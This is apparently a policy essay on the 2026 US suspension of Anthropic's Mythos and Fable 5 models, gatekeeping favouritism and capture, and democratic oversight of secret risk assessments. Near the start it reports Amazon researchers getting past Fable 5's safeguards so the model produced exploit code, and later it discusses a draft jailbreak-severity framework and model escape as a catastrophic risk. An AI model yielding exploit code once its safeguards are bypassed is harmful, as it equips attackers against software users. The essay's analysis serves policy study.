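The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Officials heard about it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

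Coinlive reported that David Sacks, who led White House policy on AI, argued that Anthropic was responsible for fixing the hole because it had itself called Mythos a "cyber weapon" that needed regulation. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company hadn't taken a request for a fix seriously enough and said it had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was out of reach at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The White House called the bans "a last resort", according to the think tank CEPA.

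A second reason may have been concern about China. Semafor reported that US officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the report of Chinese access rested on a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

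Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the flaws as minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop every developer from releasing new models. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process, and thought that a letter sent on a Friday evening met none of these requirements.

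Later tests gave some support to Anthropic's account of the facts. The company reported that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a claim that had just done it great harm, so the results need checking, but other laboratories could easily repeat them. The government's action also had some benefit, because Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests.

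Some security professionals sided with Anthropic and asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that limiting access disadvantaged defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. A critic quoted in Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* said that the researchers hadn't bypassed a guardrail, because finding and fixing flaws is what defenders do every day. This is a strong objection to the ban on Fable 5, but a weaker one to the ban on Mythos 5, which could help an attacker much more.

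### A blunt law and a political quarrel

The law that Lutnick used was almost bound to produce a distinction by nationality, because export controls exist to stop things reaching foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two legal grounds. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other applies when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner.

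It also found that the department had long taken the opposite view of remote access. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, officials had said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not an export. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests they thought the existing law didn't cover it. One of Anthropic's customers, with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

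The mismatch between the government's reasons and its order is evidence against the government. A worry about China could justify removing one South Korean company, but not Canada's cyber centre, which had got access to Mythos just over a week before the ban, according to BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is also as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the order would not have affected Americans if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality.

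Officials also talked about national advantage. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*). But politicians say such things about most policies, and the first two weeks of the ban hurt American users as much as anyone.

Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and weapons, and Trump had ordered government agencies to stop using its products. But OpenAI, which got on better with the White House, also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that June at the government's request. The two cases aren't quite equal, because Anthropic received an order with penalties attached rather than a request.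 Still, they suggest that a general fear of these models explains more than the quarrel does.

Washington let Fable 5 return to users worldwide on 1 July, which is the strongest evidence that it wasn't simply reserving the technology for Americans. The strongest evidence of favouritism is that a US organisation on the list waited two weeks to regain Mythos 5, while the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September.

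### How the allies reacted

European politicians called Washington's power to cut them off a "kill switch". Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that a French far-right leader said countries without their own advanced models would always depend on the choices of other powers. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if the United States one day turned AI off, it could damage its customers' economies and destroy the AI companies. Mondo's *Amerika može preko noći da isključi vještačku inteligenciju*, citing TechCrunch, describes a plan discussed at the summit to give a group of "trusted partners" secure access to American models. Members would have to use the models to strengthen their defences against shared rivals such as China. It was unclear whether the plan would help a start-up in Paris or Bangalore whose product might stop working overnight.

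The plan would favour more countries, but it would still be favouritism, since it would presumably exclude Ghana. The resentment also outlasted the ban. In October, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the short shutoff was still increasing Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

A catalogue's gatekeeper could not cut off access in this way, because nobody can make a reader forget an entry. Defenders who have read an entry are therefore safer from sudden policy changes than Mythos users were. But a gatekeeper that knows admission is permanent has more reason to be strict, and to prefer its own nationals, when first deciding whom to admit.

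### Named countries and closed markets

The US government had restricted access by country before, though more narrowly. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred institutions in six "countries of concern" from its controlled-access databases, many of which hold Americans' genetic and health records. The six were China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The NIH wanted to stop hostile governments from exploiting the data. The Justice Department used the same list in a wider rule on selling or transferring Americans' sensitive data.

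This ban was better designed than the June directive. The NIH published the list, so everyone could see who was on it and argue about it, and the ban did not apply to Canadian or British scientists. It also matched the stated danger more closely, because Chinese law can require organisations to help the country's intelligence services, whatever an individual scientist intends.

But the ban treats everyone at an institution alike. A cancer researcher in Shanghai who has used the data honestly for ten years loses access on the same day as a spy, and she cannot regain it with evidence of her own good conduct. Cuba's place on the list also looks more like a product of foreign policy than a response to its capacity to exploit genetic data. If a catalogue's gatekeeper adopted a list of this kind, it would exclude some people because of diplomatic disputes that have nothing to do with who is likely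 to leak.

China is reportedly planning restrictions on its own AI models too, and it already uses export controls in this way. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to its public list of exports that need a licence. The timing suggested it wanted a say in the sale.

Chinese restrictions would remove a fallback that foreigners had in June. Someone in Accra who lost access to Fable 5 could turn to a Chinese model, and Anthropic itself said that one of those models could do what had alarmed the Americans. Investors had warned that the freeze would help China's open models catch up. If China and the United States both restrict their best models, each can say that it is only being as careful as the other, and defenders elsewhere will have to persuade one of them to grant access.

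### Writing the criteria

Favouritism towards firms often works through capture, in which a decision meant to serve the public is bent towards the interests of those it should constrain. A firm can capture a gatekeeper without bribery by writing its criteria. If the rules for the entry on zip rot require applicants to have ten years' experience of coating metal with wax, they may sound responsible, but they will admit the country's oldest wax manufacturer and exclude a start-up with a better polymer.

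Something like this could happen with jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. After the ban, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft an industry framework for rating how severe jailbreaks are. One purpose is to give governments a standard for deciding when to act, which none had in June. The companies would therefore be helping to set the threshold at which officials restrict their products.

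The draft rates a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

The first of these would have scored the Amazon report low, since weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic has therefore proposed a rule that would probably have settled its recent dispute in its own favour. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the question is a good one. A catalogue's gatekeeper should ask it too, since an entry that adds nothing to a public textbook isn't worth guarding. The rule also works against whichever company has the most capable model, which has often been Anthropic, because a jailbreak of that model takes an attacker furthest beyond existing tools.

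Its weakness is that the companies set the baseline. Each time one of them releases a stronger model, the next jailbreak looks less serious, until a method that would have been alarming in 2025 scores close to nothing. An independent drafter might have added a limit that stays fixed as models improve. Anthropic has invited other companies to join the drafting, but its post doesn't invite hospitals, foreign governments or anyone else who would suffer from a mistake.

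Interview research supports the worry that industry could set the terms of regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers think the problem is. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of the information that officials receive.

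The figures are two years old, and they record what a small group of specialists worried about, not how often capture happened. The experts mainly feared that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The events of 2026 don't fit the first two fears well. A government switched off a leading company's best product, and the company responded by asking for strong regulation of every developer. NDTV reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises the White House and wants wide release, said his side was losing.

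The third fear and the worry about information still look reasonable. In June, officials acted on Amazon's report about an Anthropic product, and much of the evidence against the report came from Anthropic. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, develops competing models, belongs to Glasswing, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is now helping to draft the severity ratings. These interests conflict, and the ban hurt a company Amazon partly owns, so it is hard to accuse Amazon of acting for commercial advantage. Even so, a gatekeeper should know about all these interests before treating such a report as neutral.

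### Supplying the experts

A gatekeeper that can't judge an entry has to rely on people who can, and in AI many of them work at the companies. In its 30 June post, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most important models, technical staff to work alongside official evaluators, a significant allocation of computing power and help with joint research. This should improve the evaluations, but officials would be testing Anthropic's models partly with Anthropic's own staff and computing power, and would be worse off if the company withdrew its help.

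People also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote with David Relman about preventing mirror life, has agreed to join Anthropic as its head of global affairs. Nothing suggests that money influenced his earlier views, and hiring someone who takes catastrophic risks seriously may make a company behave better. But each such move leaves one fewer independent expert for a gatekeeper to consult.

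GISAID, a database of virus sequences, shows a less obvious form of this problem, in which the experts depend on the gatekeeper. It opened in 2008, soon after Indonesia's complaints about its flu samples. Scientists in countries with outbreaks feared that others would publish or patent discoveries made from their data, so GISAID's users register under their own names, credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences, and agree not to pass the sequences on. Many laboratories that distrusted fully open databases were willing to share on these terms, and GISAID became the main store of coronavirus genomes during the COVID-19 pandemic.

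GISAID's rules have long caused disputes. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed a letter urging researchers to put coronavirus sequences in fully open databases as well, because GISAID's restrictions made the data hard to reuse. Scientists in poorer countries have often defended those restrictions as their only protection against better-equipped competitors.

In March 2023, GISAID temporarily suspended an international group's access. The group had used data uploaded by Chinese scientists to find genetic traces of raccoon dogs in swabs from the Wuhan market linked to many early COVID-19 cases. GISAID accused the group of breaking its rules, which protect contributors from being scooped, and the group denied it.

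Whoever was right, GISAID had written the rule, interpreted it, and punished the people it thought had broken it. It had no neutral arbiter of the kind Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen investigated GISAID for *Science* and reported the next month that it was hard to establish who governed it, and that some scientists were afraid to criticise it in case they lost access.

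The users of any catalogue are the people best able to tell whether its gatekeeper treats applicants unfairly, but they also have the most to lose by saying so. GISAID wasn't protecting a large firm, and many of its defenders come from the countries that gatekeepers usually neglect. So a catalogue could give poorer countries a fair share of the seats and still fall under the personal control of whoever runs the office.

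### Selling the head start

Suppose one wax manufacturer reads the entry on zip rot a year before its competitors. It can adjust its wax to stop the crystal, patent the formula and sell it as tested against a threat that it isn't allowed to describe. Its competitors can't find out what their wax is supposed to resist. By the time they can read the entry, the city has signed a ten-year contract with the first manufacturer.

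Early access to Mythos had commercial value of this kind. Some Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with 138 collections of code, in 12 days, and that a review of that size used to take a larger team several months.

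Booz Allen sells this sort of work, much of it to the US government. If its account is accurate, a competitor without Mythos would have to bid for the same contract with a bigger team and a later deadline. A software supplier could also advertise its product as vetted by Mythos, and a buyer choosing between two similar products would probably prefer the vetted one. Companies have been keen to publicise their access, as Payward and the firm in Jaipur did.

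The evidence for harm is much weaker. The partners counted their own flaws, and Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed, so the total can't show how much safer the partners became. No public data shows that a firm lost a contract because it was excluded. Customers also benefited when their suppliers fixed flaws, even if those suppliers talked about it too much.

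An advantage like this is a side effect of early access, and becomes capture only if it influences who gets access next. That could happen if existing partners advise on admissions, or if they persuade the gatekeeper to raise its standards after they have met the current ones. A gatekeeper could easily reduce the temptation by banning partners from using access in their advertising, requiring them to share on fixed terms any defence they find, and giving their competitors access after a set number of months. The last rule wouldn't suit the most dangerous catalogue entries, so for those the gatekeeper would have to rely more on the sharing of defences.

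### Telling favouritism from caution

Limited computing power is one of two innocent explanations for the pattern of access to Mythos. Large models are expensive to run, and a company that can serve only 50 organisations has to leave out nearly everyone. Scarcity would also explain why Anthropic at first let subscribers use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance when it returned in July. The price of Mythos has since fallen by about two-thirds, to $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so a shortage was probably a better explanation in April than in November.

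But scarcity can explain only how many organisations got in, not why most of them were American. An agency that tests a model occasionally also uses very little computing power compared with a company like Amazon.

The other explanation is that foreign applicants are harder to vet. Anthropic knows American companies better, and the US government can check an American's record far more easily than a Ghanaian's. This explains a good deal, including part of ENISA's long wait, but not the reported treatment of the UK's AI institute. Anthropic had already trusted the institute to test the original Mythos and to help test Fable 5's safeguards before release. If the institute asked for Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic refused, vetting is unlikely to be the reason. However, the evidence for the refusal comes from one unnamed person, and the two sides may have disagreed about terms.

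A good test would be how the gatekeeper treats other institutions in the same position. A gatekeeper that keeps admitting organisations it has already vetted, whatever their country, is probably being careful. Caution is a poor explanation if foreign organisations lose access each time a new model or catalogue entry arrives while similar domestic ones keep it.

A more rigorous method comes from research on hiring discrimination. In the early 2000s, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 made-up CVs, giving similar applicants names that sounded either white or Black. Applicants with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more calls. An auditor could test a gatekeeper the same way, with its agreement, by slipping made-up applications among the real ones.

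Suppose the auditor writes 200 equally good applications from fastener laboratories and gives half of them addresses in Boston and half addresses in Accra. The reviewers admit 70 of the Boston applicants and 50 of the Accra applicants. If location made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1 per cent of the time. With only ten applications from each city, a gap of seven to five would be almost no evidence of bias, so this method wouldn't work for a gatekeeper with a handful of applicants a year.

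The gap would not yet prove favouritism, because the reviewers might reasonably think a leak from Accra would go unpunished. So the auditor would write a third set, also from Accra, in which Ghana's government promises to prosecute leaks and the chemist agrees to work only in a secure regional facility. If the reviewers admit about 70 of those, they were worried about leaks, but if they still admit only 50, they cared about something else.

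Detecting capture needs a different audit, because gatekeepers might treat all applications identically under criteria that favour the firms that wrote them. An auditor could record who proposed each rule and check which applicants would have got in without it. A single rule that excludes its proposer's competitors is weak evidence of capture, since a strict rule may be a good one, but twenty such rules would be hard to attribute to chance.

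The June directive would fail even a simple version of these checks, because outsiders had nothing to compare. Lutnick's letters were private, and the press learned their contents from copies. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that every developer would know the threshold. Hoefer adds that when officials make policy through private decisions, each one becomes a precedent, and together they can work as a rule before anyone has debated it. A government that published its thresholds could still favour its own country, but an excluded ally could point to an uncontrolled model that met the same threshold.

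## Can secret assessment be squared with democratic accountability?

The letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave no reason, but customers could see that something had happened. If officials sealed the entry on zip rot, the public would see no change. The chemist in Accra still wouldn't know about the crystal, and voters couldn't judge the decision because they wouldn't know it had been made.

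*Democratic Secrecy*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), describes the general problem. Citizens of a democracy need to be able to judge what officials do on their behalf, which they can't do without knowing about it. But some policies, including ones most citizens want, work only if officials keep the details secret. For example, publishing the number plates of unmarked police cars would defeat their purpose, even in a town that approves of them. Democratic values can therefore support keeping a secret as well as revealing it, so the conflict isn't simply between democracy and security.

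Thompson offered two ways to ease the conflict. Officials can keep a secret only as long as necessary, then disclose it so that citizens can still judge it later. They can also practise second-order publicity, which means keeping some content secret while openly debating and publishing the rules for what is kept secret. The town could debate in public whether to have unmarked cars, then publish the old number plates once it has sold them. Both work less well for a catalogue.

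### When a secret never expires

Later disclosure, like Anthropic's temporary restrictions, suits a software flaw much better than a pathogen recipe. It might suit zip rot if the world switched to plastic zips. American rules already allow for secrets that stay dangerous. Under a 2009 executive order, most classified records of historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, but agencies can hold back information that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. They can keep the key design concepts of such weapons secret for more than 50 years.

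Disclosure may also come too late to penalise anyone. An official who wrongly sealed an entry in 2027 will probably have retired by 2052, and the government that appointed her will have left office long before then.

A gatekeeper could ease both problems by setting a separate release date for each part of the record. It might keep the recipe sealed permanently but, after two years, publish the judges' names, their votes and the number of applicants they refused. Citizens could then learn that three officials had outvoted the panel's only two scientists to seal an entry, without learning anything about the technology.

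Later readers would also need to know that nobody had rewritten the record while it was sealed, which they could check using cryptography. When the curator seals an entry, she adds a long random string to it, puts the whole text through a public formula that turns it into a number, and publishes the number. Without the random string, an attacker could work out a short entry by running guesses through the formula until one matched. Changing even a comma would give a completely different number, so when the entry opens, anyone can rerun the formula and confirm that the text is the original. This wouldn't prove that the entry was accurate, and it wouldn't reveal an entry that never got a number.

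### Debating the rules in public

Second-order publicity looks like the better answer for lasting dangers. Without reading any entries, citizens can debate how much harm justifies secrecy, who may read an entry and who hears appeals. This works well when everybody already knows about the kind of danger. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, for instance, reveal that some data on pandemic viruses needs guarding, but most attackers will already know that.

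A public log of sealed assessments works badly for a danger that attackers have not thought of. Suppose an attacker could target any of 10,000 kinds of everyday object, and the log lists a sealed entry under "clothing fasteners", which covers 20 of them. That label cuts his search by a factor of 500. A label such as "consumer goods", covering 5,000 kinds, would only halve it, but would give citizens almost no information.

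One way to reconcile secrecy with accountability is to describe the harm without naming the technology. Citizens don't need to know what the technology is to judge whether secrecy is reasonable, but they do need to know roughly how much damage an attack could do, how much skill it would take and whether a defence exists. An attacker who reads that something cheap could cause over $1 billion of damage would still learn that it's worth looking for, which is an attention hazard, but he wouldn't learn where to look.

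A log doesn't help if the keepers of a secret won't admit that it exists. The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), called a secret shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something and can guess roughly what, and deep if outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. He treated depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out. Citizens can debate the rules for a shallow secret but not those for a deep one, because they don't know that anyone is applying such rules.

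By Pozen's measures, a catalogue with a published size and published rules would be a fairly shallow secret, even if every entry stayed classified. Its keepers could object that admitting it exists will encourage rival governments to compile their own. That is a real drawback, but most governments probably already assume that their rivals study future weapons.

### Leaving it to the experts

Some people would argue that citizens don't need to check secret assessments at all. The political scientist Robert Dahl took this view seriously in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), calling it guardianship, the idea that a qualified minority should rule because it knows best. Nuclear strategy seemed the ideal case, since it is technical, mistakes could kill millions, and few voters have time to master it. A catalogue looks like an even better case, because debating some entries would give attackers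 the idea, whereas people can debate nuclear strategy without giving anyone a bomb.

Dahl rejected guardianship all the same. He had no objection to trusting experts, but a patient who trusts a surgeon can still refuse the operation, and people who hand themselves over to guardians lose that right. He also argued that the decisions were partly moral, and that strategists had no special claim to judge how many deaths to risk to deter a war. Even their technical judgements were shaky, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. He thought Americans had already left these decisions to guardians without ever choosing to.

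Both arguments apply to a catalogue. Deciding whether to accept a slightly higher risk of a leak for the sake of people in Accra is a moral judgement too. The curators are also predicting technologies that don't exist yet, so they have few past predictions for anyone to check.

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy because they let one leader kill millions without the consent of the legislature or the population. Americans learned only decades later that some presidents had considered using nuclear weapons. Scarry wants governments to get rid of them, and an oversight committee would not satisfy her.

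Her argument carries over only partly, because reading a catalogue doesn't itself kill anyone and sealing it may save lives. It is a stronger objection to actions a government takes because of a sealed entry. If officials quarantined a city and refused to say why, the residents would be obeying an order whose grounds they couldn't examine. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Scarry argued that an emergency doesn't excuse a government from deliberating, because people can deliberate beforehand and then practise, as they do with resuscitation. A legislature could similarly decide in public, in advance, which powers a sealed entry may justify.

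Officials often argue that secrecy is necessary. Defenders of this view present the survival of the state and effective government as democratic goods in themselves, according to a 2026 post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. The same post objects that secret policies create a "knowledge deficit" that prevents people from holding officials to account, and that they exclude citizens from making the rules they live under. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity can't make secrecy legitimate. So officials may be right that a catalogue entry has to stay closed and still lack the kind of authority that gives a rejected applicant reason to accept their decision.

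### Three projects that Congress hadn't heard about

The closest known precedent for a secret catalogue is American defence and intelligence agencies' secret study of biological weapons that an enemy might use, which *The New York Times* revealed on 4 September 2001. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) describes three of the projects. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. The CIA hired a contractor to rebuild and test a Soviet-designed bomblet. A third agency, part of the Defense Department, built a mock production plant to see what someone could do with equipment that anyone can buy.

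For about two decades, American biodefence had been reasonably open, and Congress had received detailed annual reports on threat assessments. In the late 1990s, as officials worried more about terrorism, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began to do some of this work in secret. Nobody told Congress about the change, and even the staff of the National Security Council didn't know about all of the work. In Pozen's terms, these secrets were deep enough that the people responsible for oversight didn't know to ask about them.

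The projects' legality under the Biological Weapons Convention was also disputed. The treaty bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so whether an agent is allowed depends on its purpose. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Bush administration said that all three projects were legal because their intent was defensive. Some international lawyers answered that the ban on delivery systems has no exception for defensive intent, so rebuilding the bomblet broke it. They argued that such an exception would let a government build every part of a weapon and call it research.

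Tucker leaves the legal question open but shows how secrecy weakened the American position. Members of the convention exchange annual declarations about their biodefence work, and Washington had presented its own as the standard for others while leaving out all three projects. If Iran had done the same, he wrote, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty. In August 2001 the administration had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because visits might expose classified threat assessments. Americans had to judge that reason without knowing about the three projects, which became public some weeks later.

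His wider criticism was that creating new pathogens to study them makes everyone less safe. Defensive and offensive research look alike from outside, so rivals respond to what a country can do and ignore its stated intentions. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* similarly concludes that funding such assessments weakens the norm against deliberately spreading disease and makes attacks more likely. Neither article measures this effect, and doing so would be hard.

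Tucker's argument is weaker on the value of predicting future weapons. He thought predictions were a poor guide to defence because analysts tend to assume an enemy would solve a problem the way they would. He also thought terrorists were unlikely to master advanced biotechnology for several years, but those years have passed. Two of the three projects copied weapons that others had already designed, so they required little prediction. Tucker accepted that the government might occasionally need to test a drug or vaccine against a pathogen that another country had already made, with the president's special authorisation. A catalogue avoids part of his objection because writing an entry creates no pathogen. But a rival who discovered a secret list of possible weapons might well mistake it for a plan to build them.

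His first remedy was a form of second-order publicity. The United States should declare every biodefence project, including the classified ones, and leave out only the technical details that would help an attacker. Openness would be the default, so any agency that wanted secrecy would have to justify it. The argument over the three projects suggests that this was feasible, because critics could dispute their legality knowing only roughly what each one did.

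Tucker also wanted outsiders to review compliance. Each agency was checking its own programmes against the treaty, and the Defense Department's review group didn't answer to the State Department, which leads on interpreting arms-control treaties. The planned NSABB, which later reviewed the bird flu papers, would have no say over research that was classified from the start. He proposed detailed reports to the intelligence committees in Congress and a board drawn from several agencies, with authority over projects whose existence the government doesn't acknowledge. He admitted that officials could collude, particularly in extreme secrecy, and cited a Justice Department memorandum which argued that the president could disregard laws against torture.

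### Overseers who can't speak

The usual compromise is to report to legislators with security clearance, since voters can remove a legislator. The political theorist Rahul Sagar objects in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that elections check officials only if voters, and rivals for their offices, have the information to judge them. An overseer who learns a secret has to keep it, so voters can't tell whether she is asking hard questions or has become complicit. They then need someone to check her as well, and a second cleared committee would have the same problem.

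The American record partly supports him. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't fully evaluate a secret surveillance programme because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which the public heard of more than two years later, after *The New York Times* had exposed the programme. A legislator told about zip rot on the same terms couldn't ask a chemist whether the danger was real.

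Legislators can sometimes raise the alarm without revealing the secret. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a law on surveillance. He couldn't say what the interpretation was. Little changed until Edward Snowden leaked documents on the mass collection of phone records two years later. Wyden's warning told voters that there was a secret interpretation to worry about, but they had no way of knowing whether he was exaggerating.

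Cleared legislators are still useful despite Sagar's criticism. They can refuse money for a project, and an official who must explain herself to a hostile senator may behave better even if nobody else hears the explanation. But voters can check the gatekeeper through these legislators only as far as they trust the legislators. Such trust is scarce, and according to *Official Secrecy*, secrecy itself helps create the conditions for paranoid thinking.

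### What Californians get to see

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts a version of this arrangement into law for AI. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

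Each large developer must regularly assess the catastrophic risks of using its models inside the company and send a summary to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for submitting the summaries. They are the closest thing to a secret catalogue that the law requires, because they can describe dangers in models that nobody outside the company has used.

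| What the developer or employee provides | Who receives it | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Everyone | The full text, apart from redactions |
| Report on each new model | Everyone | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, apart from redactions |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | Nothing |
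| Reports of critical safety incidents | Cal OES | At most, an anonymised yearly overview |
| Reports from whistleblowers | The Attorney General, among others | At most, an anonymised yearly overview |

The summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly overviews sent to the Legislature and the Governor don't have to cover them. The law doesn't expressly require anyone to publish the overviews, but the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an online register of agency reports, lists the first incident report as due on 1 January 2027 and has a column for a link.

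Legislators may know little more about the summaries than the public does. The law expressly lets state officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, but it has no such provision for the internal-risk summaries. A legislator might therefore have to rely on Cal OES to tell her if it found a summary alarming.

By Thompson's standards, the law does quite well on publishing the rules. The Legislature debated in public which documents would be secret. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify limits on public access, and they did so on the grounds that the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A company that redacts a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why.

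The law provides poorly for later disclosure. It sets no date for making the summaries public. A company must keep the unredacted versions of its published documents for five years, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. After the five years, the company may be free to delete them.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the law's general approach. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The report calls the law a first step and recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Before the bill passed, legislators removed one means of evaluation, a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, to answer opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.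 Companies that break the law face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue for a large developer.

The state has since begun to restore the missing part. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, one setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other a state register of auditors. In November his administration proposed mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Legislature would have to pass these recommendations. For now, if a confidential summary described an imminent catastrophe,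 Cal OES could read it but would have no power under this framework to order the model shut down.

### What each device lets a citizen check

No single device does everything that Thompson's two answers require. It is useful to compare devices by what an ordinary citizen could check for herself and what she would still have to accept on trust.

| Device | What she can check | What she has to trust |
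|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Whether the rules are reasonable | That the gatekeeper follows them |
| Decision logs | How often the gatekeeper seals entries or refuses readers, and whether it misses review dates | The reasons for each decision |
| Cleared legislators | Whether her representative sits on the committee, and how she votes on budgets and laws | That she asks good questions in private |
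| Outside auditors | Whether an independent reader agreed with the gatekeeper, and how often | The auditor's competence and independence |
| Citizen panels | Whether people like her would draw the line in the same place | Decisions on entries the panel couldn't read |
| Expiry dates | Whether entries open on time and, once they do, whether sealing them made sense | Everything until then, and for some entries always |

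Publishing the criteria for secrecy is easy and reveals little if the criteria describe harm. They are much more useful alongside a log like the one Navaie proposed for AI safety papers, because citizens can compare the two. If the criteria allow secrecy only for dangers without a defence, but half the sealed entries in the log are for dangers that have one, citizens can see that the gatekeeper has broken its own rule.

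Auditors can check whether entries were sealed for good reason, which the log can't show. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 sealed entries and the curators had no good reason to seal 10 per cent of them. An auditor who reads 30 entries chosen at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of those (1 − 0.9^30), and she can publish the number of bad decisions in her sample without describing any entry. If only 1 per cent of the entries were wrongly sealed, her chance would fall to about 26 per cent, so sampling can expose frequent wrongful sealing but is likely to miss rare cases. The sample also has to be drawn publicly from all the numbered entries, or the gatekeeper could steer her away from embarrassing ones.

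The evaluators who now work inside AI companies are a partial test of whether secret assessment can be democratically accountable. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to match it. METR has the right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, which Sagar's silent overseers lack. That right is valuable because it lets citizens know that a disagreement exists even when they can't see what it is about.

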